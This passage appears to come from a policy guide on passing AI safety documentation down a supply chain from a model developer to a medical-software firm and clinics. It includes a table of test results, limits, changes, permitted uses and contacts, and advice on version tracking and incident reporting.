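The EU's rules on documentation, limitations and access are a good basis for a handover. So is the guidance from Williams and colleagues, who propose that developers recommend tests for modified models, number their versions clearly and warn fine-tuners about risky changes. Fine-tuners, in their proposal, would update the developer's documentation and report incidents. The table lists five items for the clinic example, based on these rules and proposals. No law yet requires all five, but the companies could put them in their contracts.

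| Item | Developer to medical-software firm | Firm to clinics | Clinics to firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Harmful compliance rates, results with the safeguards off, and enough detail to repeat the refusal test | Rates for the reference model and the fine-tuned one on the same requests, and the share of legitimate questions refused | Results of tests on records, urgent messages and bookings |
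| Known limits | Weak languages, subjects the testers left out, and attacks that still work | Types of patient and medical question that the tests did not cover | Failures that appeared only in use |
| Changes made | Version number and what changed since the last one | Reference model, type of training data, fine-tuning method, and any repair or compression | Instructions, tools, filters and settings that differ from the firm's defaults |
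| Permitted uses | Uses that the developer forbids or has not tested | Whether the assistant may give doses or judge urgency, and when a person must check its replies | What the clinics actually use it for |
| Contact for flaws | A named team and how quickly it replies | The same, plus a number for urgent cases | A person who can switch the assistant off |

The firm has to name the exact checkpoint in its test results, because a clinic that received a new version in May can't rely on a statement that the model was "tested for safety in March". The firm should also give the number of test requests, the limit it set in advance and, if it released the best of several versions, how many it trained.

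Developers have good reason to withhold some details of their tests. The firm needs to know that experts tested whether the model would help with nerve agents and what they concluded, but it doesn't need the questions or the model's most useful answers. A full description of an attack that still works could also help attackers, so the developer can instead describe the kind of attack and offer to run it on the firm's version of the model.

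The list of changes lets the next organisation judge which earlier test results still hold. If the clinics learn that the firm fine-tuned the model on conversations from adult patients only, they can guess that answers to teenagers need extra testing. If the firm tells them only the model's name, "Clinic Assistant 4", they have to test everything themselves or trust all the earlier results. Many published models come with descriptions too poor for this judgement, so a clinic should ask for the list before it buys.

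The permitted uses should be specific enough for someone to notice a breach. A warning that a model is "not a substitute for professional advice" protects the seller better than the patient. A clinic can write "Do not let the assistant tell a patient that chest pain can wait" into the instructions and test whether the assistant complies.

Clinics and firms also have to pass information back up the chain. The firm can't know that a clinic has given the assistant access to prescriptions unless the clinic tells it. When the developer withdraws a version because of a flaw, it can warn only the firms whose contact details it has, which for an open-weight model may be very few. A firm that downloads such a model should sign up for the developer's notices the same day and keep a list of which clinics run each version.
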